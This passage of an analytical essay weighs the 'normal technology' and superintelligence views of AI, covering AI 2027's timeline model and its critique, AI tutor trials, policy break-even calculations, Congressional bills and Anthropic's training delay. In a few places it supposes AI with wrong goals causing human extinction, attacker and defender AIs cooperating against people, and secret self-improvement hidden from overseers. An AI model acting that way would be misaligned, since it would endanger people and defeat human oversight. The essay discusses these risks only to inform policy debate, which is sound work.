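The other reply is that several routes can lead to the same outcome. Lifland told Filan that once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals, human extinction is "overdetermined", and the biological weapon in *AI 2027* is one way it could happen. If three independent routes each had an 11% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Here, though, correlation lowers the combined chance. If all three routes depend on the same doubtful assumption and succeed or fail together, it stays at 11%.

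Critics also shouldn't count a detail as one of a scenario's assumptions if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. *AI 2027* would be just as alarming if Chinese spies stole the model in a different month. Its assumption that AI will have the wrong goals matters much more, because the extinction ending depends on it.

A forecast of a future without surprises is also detailed, because it must be right about every year it covers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies for decades. If the chance of a break from that pattern were 5% a year, the pattern would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty.

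### How a critic found mistakes in AI 2027's model

The story *AI 2027* came with a computer model that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, went through the code and found many faults. The longest part of titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) concerns how the model extended METR's measurements of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

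The model started with tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. In the version that titotal disliked most, which the authors thought had a 45% chance of being right, that length first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The times add up to

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

however many doublings there are. AI would therefore be able to complete tasks of unlimited length before the end of 2029, no matter where it started. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's single likeliest date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

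METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew two very different curves that fitted them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while on the other, AI could complete tasks a few months long by then. Running the model backwards also implied that AI progress had sped up by about two thirds since 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI was speeding it up by only 3% to 30%. A graph that the forecasters had shared widely didn't come from the model.

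The authors apologised for the graph and paid titotal $500 through a scheme that rewards people for finding mistakes. A bug caused most of the problem with the backwards run, and fixing it moved the median date by nine months. With Lifland's settings, the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

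The AI Futures Project still defends the idea behind the curve. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so if an AI were better than people at every task, there would be no limit on the length of the tasks it could do, and the measure would have to reach infinity at some point. titotal replied that near the end of the curve, AI goes from tasks of a thousand working years to tasks of ten thousand in about five weeks. AI speeding up research can't explain this jump, because the model counts that effect separately. The argument that the measure must eventually reach infinity seems sound, but it gives no reason to expect this in 2029 rather than 2049, and the model was supposed to estimate the date.

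They also disagree about whether such models are worth having. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a model with so little evidence behind it, and declined to offer another forecast. The model's authors replied that combining a model with intuition is better than relying on intuition alone. The model depended heavily on its makers' intuitions, and Lifland agreed that its many adjustable settings were a reason to distrust it. But because the code was published, outsiders could find mistakes that changed the forecast by more than two years. Nobody could check Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" in this way, because it involves no calculation.

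By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a method that readers can check by hand. Kokotajlo guessed that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that they would need to be 20 times as fast before AI could replace them. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Someone who thinks each doubling takes ten months would get 42 months. All three numbers are guesses, but people who disagree about the result can see which guess accounts for the difference.

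### Tests and observations that could settle something

Narayanan and Kapoor think most AI benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning a high score doesn't show that an AI has the ability people care about. In the joint Asterisk essay, they say an AI could fix the software faults in one popular benchmark better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kokotajlo's side agrees there is a gap between scores and real ability but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of research engineering as important evidence about how soon AI could automate AI research.

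Studies of present harms can have the same weakness. Suppose an audit finds that software wrongly rejects 6% of insurance claims. Some customers are losing money they are owed, but the auditors can't tell whether the software is worse than the clerks it replaced unless they also know how the clerks would have decided the same claims.

The joint essay ends by calling for measurements that could show early which camp's future is coming. Low unemployment can't distinguish between the two, because both camps expect it for now. People who hold each of the four views could name more useful observations in advance, such as those in this table.

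| View | An observation that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence view | AI does nearly all the research at a leading company for two years, and progress doesn't speed up |
| Normal technology view | Most insurers and hospitals reorganise their work around AI within three years of a good enough product |
| Present-harms view | The worst new harms come from abilities that nobody could have studied in earlier systems |
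| Advanced AI short of superintelligence matters most | Employers replace much of the workforce in several democracies, and governments still serve former workers just as well |

### Whether AI tutors will replace most teaching by 2032

The claim that AI tutors will replace most teaching by 2032 includes a date but not how capable the tutors are or what counts as replacement. Suppose it means that students will get more than half of their lessons from software, with no teacher leading the lesson.

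Two randomised trials of AI tutors reported results in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers used Google's AI in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in Tennessee, where students practised mathematics on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo.

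The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The last column shows where an average student would end up if scores follow a bell curve.

| Trial | Who took part | Effect | Average student moves from the 50th percentile to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes | +0.26 | 60th |
| Tennessee | Low-performing students in 18 middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | 52nd or 53rd |
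| Tennessee, estimate for a full year of active participation | The same students | +0.14 | 56th |

The Sierra Leone result is the most encouraging, and it is good evidence that a teacher with an AI tutor can do better than a teacher with ordinary classwork. But teachers led those lessons, so the result is not evidence about classes without a teacher. The trial also covered only 12 schools (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*), so it can't show whether the gain would be as large elsewhere.

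The choice of units also greatly affects how large the result sounds. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The same gain sounds much smaller when expressed as ten percentile places in eight weeks. The conversion to years implies that students in those countries typically improve by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

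In Tennessee, students gained about as much as they would have from Khan Academy without AI, so the small improvement is little evidence about how well the tutor works. Most students hardly used the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages contained only an answer. A Stanford study described in LA School Report found even less use of another tutor. Students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

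In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, preferred the higher Tennessee figure, the estimate for a full year of active participation. That figure is a fair one to use for keen students. But a school that replaced its teachers would have to teach the others too, and Khan had already told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. Getting bored students to try the next problem is a large part of a teacher's job, and so far these tutors have mostly failed at it.

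The Tennessee trial gave students Khan Academy and the AI tutor together. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers need to compare the same practice software with and without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* did this with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Those with the AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately.

These trials are evidence against replacing teachers with the tutors that schools have used so far. They can't rule it out for 2032, because tutors will probably improve a great deal by then. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, shows that the Sierra Leone researchers finished collecting data in December 2025, so even that tutor is already a year old. A better tutor might notice when a student is stuck and start the conversation itself, and any prediction for 2032 based on the 17% figure assumes that tutors won't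 do this.

Saying that a superintelligence would teach better than any human doesn't help either. It probably would, but that doesn't make it likely to arrive by 2032, and schools do more than explain things. Someone has to look after nine-year-olds while their parents work, and parents and governments may want that person to teach as well. LA School Report quotes a member of staff in one district who says that extra help for struggling students "has to come from a human teacher". Anyone who imagines a superintelligence in the classroom also can't assume that the rest of society would stay as it is in 2026. If a superintelligence did most adults' jobs, many parents would be at home during the day, and preparing children for work would no longer be a reason to send them to school.

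The single claim therefore has to become at least two conditional claims. If AI tutors improve steadily but still depend on students to make an effort, teachers will almost certainly lead most lessons in 2032. If strong AGI arrives by 2029, AI could probably do most of the explaining and marking by then, and whether it replaced teachers would depend mainly on what parents and governments wanted.

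To test the first conclusion, researchers could randomly assign whole classes to learn from AI for a year, with an adult present to keep order but not teach, and then give every student an independent test. If the weakest and least interested students did as well as similar students with ordinary teachers, replacement would become much more plausible. The Tennessee trial covered two school years, so a similar one that began in autumn 2027 would finish in summer 2029. Schools would then have about three years to replace most of their teaching.

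## How to decide policy when either picture could be right

A legislature usually has to pass one law for both a world with strong AGI and a world without it. Suppose a government lets only three licensed companies train the most powerful AI. If superintelligence is near, inspectors have just three companies to watch, which might help prevent a catastrophe. If AI is a normal technology, the law has given three companies control of something as useful as electricity. A hacker who found a flaw in one of their models could attack every insurer and hospital that relied on it.

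Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They would rather have governments fund research that reduces the uncertainty, and build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

### Whether speculative risks should guide decisions

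Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and research could show this. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because research today can't reveal how future crises will unfold. Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an AI catastrophe caused by wrong goals speculative, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that researchers may be able to test.

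Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a precise theory. A car insurer has records of millions of drivers, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. Nobody has either for human extinction caused by AI, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

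Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that the risk of nuclear war is no easier to estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Nobody has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust either, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to worry about.

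Alexander and his colleagues see the same mistake in the early days of COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. One projected the growth in cases forward and expected a pandemic. The other pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that predicting this one required several unproven assumptions. Alexander complains that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain of being safe. He and his colleagues accept that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and ask only that officials act on their best guess.

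They are right that the line between the two kinds of risk is blurred. The asteroid comparison also gives Narayanan and Kapoor little support, because astronomers had time to wait for better measurements when the possible impact was seven years away. With AI, the decisive evidence might arrive only after a company had built the dangerous system. The argument about freedom is harder to answer. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus employee replies that rough probabilities help people communicate and reason about unique events. That is true, but a probability good enough for discussion can still be a poor reason to forbid somebody's work. Alexander's best answer is that laws against biased software also rest on contested beliefs, and Narayanan and Kapoor support action against bias.

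The two camps also disagree about distant risks. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for whatever follows the world they describe. Alexander and his colleagues point to cities that built too few homes and countries that neglected nuclear power, where people now wish the work had started decades ago. Alexander's group accepts that officials should give distant dangers less weight because they are harder to foresee and prevent, but argues that the weight should not be zero. This argument is convincing for work that takes decades, such as training experts or negotiating a treaty, but it is a weak reason to write detailed rules now for machines that might exist in 2080, because the rules would probably regulate the wrong thing.

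### Resilience and restriction

Slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, since a hacker doesn't have to retrain a department before using a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026. They wrote it in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who shared their view of the labour market but thought AI dangerous enough for the government to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan regard a government measure as more "extraordinary" the more of these descriptions fit it:

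- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

They think governments would find it much harder to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands than to control nuclear weapons. AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a bomb, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To stop the spread, a government would have to restrict those models, then perhaps ordinary paid access, then what researchers may publish. If someone found a much cheaper way to train AI, these restrictions would fail, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

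Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience worked when computer worms began to spread across the internet. Teenagers brought down large websites, but governments didn't restrict access to computers. Software companies improved browsers and operating systems, fixed faults faster, and paid people who reported them. For years, anyone has been able to download free programs that find security flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that dangerous materials be tracked, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

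Short restrictions can also make resilience easier to build. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model with strong hacking abilities and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations early access so that they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and power grids still need help. They don't object to all restrictions. They consider American controls on chip exports modest, and say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

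Resilience has two weaknesses. First, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, it requires many agencies, companies and local governments to do their jobs well, and the American government has done little of this so far. Second, it works best when defenders can trust their own tools. Alexander and his colleagues point out that if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI both have the wrong goals, there is no defence, and the two might even cooperate against people.

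Even so, resilience is worth having under either view. A paper from RAND, an American research institute, says resilience would mostly protect margins and competitive positions if AI goes fairly well, but could determine whether organisations or nations survive if AI goes badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends resilience alongside delaying and limiting access to capabilities that favour attackers, and warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

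### How likely superintelligence has to be

A simple calculation shows when a precaution is worth its price. Suppose a measure costs society 1 if AI is normal, in any unit, and saves 20 if superintelligence is near. If p is the probability that superintelligence is near, the measure pays on average when

20p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means p must be above 1/21, or about 5%. In general, the break-even probability is cost ÷ (cost + saving).

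Nobody knows the cost or the saving, though. A licensing law might cost 1, or it might protect a monopoly for decades and cost 9. It might also fail to stop the catastrophe, or make one more likely by putting the most powerful AI under the control of a few reckless people. The table shows the effect of each possibility.

| What might happen | Average cost if AI is normal | Average saving if superintelligence is near | Break-even probability |
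|---|---|---|---|
| The original estimates are right | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| The cost is equally likely to be 1 or 9 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| The measure is equally likely to save 20 or do 10 of damage | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| The measure has only a one in ten chance of working | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| The cost is 1 or 9, and the measure has a one in ten chance of working | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Uncertainty about the saving doesn't by itself change the break-even probability. If the saving were equally likely to be 10 or 30, the average would still be 20 and the break-even probability would still be 5%. The probability rises in the table because the first estimate left out ways the measure could go wrong, as its supporters' estimates often do. A very large saving lowers it. If the measure would save 10,000, the break-even probability is about 0.01%, and almost any precaution seems worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor have good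 reason to be wary of such calculations, which are open to the same objection as Pascal's wager.

Officials can sometimes decide without an exact probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends other ways to express uncertainty about AI. If a minister thinks the chance of superintelligence soon is between 1% and 30%, she should adopt a measure that breaks even at 0.5% and reject one that breaks even at 33%. Her uncertainty matters only for measures that break even within her range, including the original one at 5%.

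She may also be able to wait. At a probability of 10%, adopting the original measure now is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 on average. Suppose research will show within a year whether superintelligence is near. If she waits and adopts the measure only if it is, she avoids the cost in the normal world but may act too late if superintelligence is near. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 20 × (1 − the chance of being too late) on average, which is better than acting now if that chance is below 45%. Evidence on timing therefore matters a lot for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for research over restriction is sensible if there is time to use the results, but much less so if AI could automate its own development next year.

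### What both camps support

Some measures are useful even if AI is a normal technology, so the case for them hardly depends on the probability of superintelligence. The joint Asterisk essay endorses several. The table gives a reason for each one under both views.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI do what people intend | Products do less harm | People may be unable to control a very capable AI with the wrong goals |
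| No independent AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons | Today's AI makes mistakes | An AI with the wrong goals has less power to misuse |
| Reports on safety measures, and independent audits during and after training | Regulators find faults sooner | Outsiders may spot a dangerous model before its release |
| Protection for whistleblowers and for independent safety researchers | Staff can report negligence | Staff can reveal a danger that the company is hiding |
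| Technical experts in government | Officials write better rules | Officials can recognise an emergency |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | People get the benefits | Defenders learn how AI behaves |
| Watching for secret, rapid self-improvement | Little is lost if it never happens | The government gets a warning |

The agreement on the first two rows is limited, because the two camps still disagree about whether controls would work on AI far more capable than people. The *AI 2027* team thinks it might make sense to let AI make important decisions one day, once it has been rigorously proven safe. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project nevertheless describe Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps "75% allies".

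In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (RAND, March 2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues look for agreement on goals instead of particular rules. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a security arrangement that keeps rival powers stable enough for anyone to build that way of living. A summary from Fudan University stresses the paper's concern with keeping options open. People from both camps could accept these goals and still argue about licences, but keeping options open is a useful aim because it favours measures that a government can reverse and preparations that it might never use.

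In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in favour of this kind of preparation. They ask the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They want governments to have the option of slowing it, and creating that option would require much less sacrifice than an immediate slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor might still worry that officials with such tools would be too eager to use them.

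### The three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

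Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version included independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size. These measures are close to what both camps had already endorsed, and people who care mainly about present harms can support them too. Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the consumer group Public Knowledge backed the July version.

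Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It fits two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three descriptions of an extraordinary measure, because companies would have to wait even if nobody had shown the model was harmful, and often because of what other people might do with it. It doesn't fit the third. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, and an act of Congress is more accountable than an informal arrangement.

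The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of research, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

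| Proposal | Parts that make sense under both views | Parts that depend mostly on superintelligence being near |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent evaluation | Blocking a model before anyone has demonstrated a serious danger |
| MONITOR | Independent evaluation | Requiring approval for every advanced model |
| SAFE AI | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do | Limits on the growth of capabilities, and a ban on fully automated research |

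The power to block a model is the hardest part to classify. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur shut down a power grid, someone who thinks AI is a normal technology might support a delay while the grid's operators fixed the flaws. A ban based on fears about what the model's successors might do makes sense only if those successors could arrive soon. So the wording of the tests will matter as much as the power to block.

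Liability is easier to defend under both views, since it makes a developer pay for harm its product caused. Putting evaluators inside companies is a stronger form of the auditing in the joint essay. They would be particularly useful against secret self-improvement, because a company could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without releasing it.

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to set up a regulator for a normal technology. But the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward after METR's assessment, and now thinks AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. If that is right, the Act's limits on automated research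 would come too late to stop such research from starting.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

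Better security makes sense under both views, because criminals could misuse a stolen model even if AI never improved itself. So does fixing a product's faults before building the next version. The delay is voluntary, so it raises none of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to government power. But it may do little to slow the approach of superintelligence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues.

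The case for Amodei's proposed waiting period depends much more on superintelligence being near. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Lifland estimates that the rule would have the following median effects if companies kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over research.

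| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find similar delays for superintelligence, 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that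 the 14-day promise amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

Even the normal technology view gives a reason to accept a short wait. If society needs decades to adapt to AI, a two-month delay in research should postpone the benefits by two months at most. That is a small loss if AI is a normal technology, so the wait could be worthwhile even if superintelligence is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor would object more strongly to who controls the rule, because Amodei wants a government agency to be able to extend the wait substantially, and they expect such powers to grow with each new model.

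Lifland thinks even the longer wait is far too short. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to resume slowly if the talks fail. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose AI's benefits.

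If AI is a normal technology, a pause of several years would do much more harm than a two-month wait. Patients would wait longer for treatments that AI helped to discover, and governments would need extensive powers over chips and research to enforce the pause. Justifying it therefore requires a higher probability that superintelligence is near, or strong evidence that the pause would prevent a disaster. Whether it would prevent one depends heavily on whether China would agree to a slowdown and whether each country could check that the other was keeping its promise.
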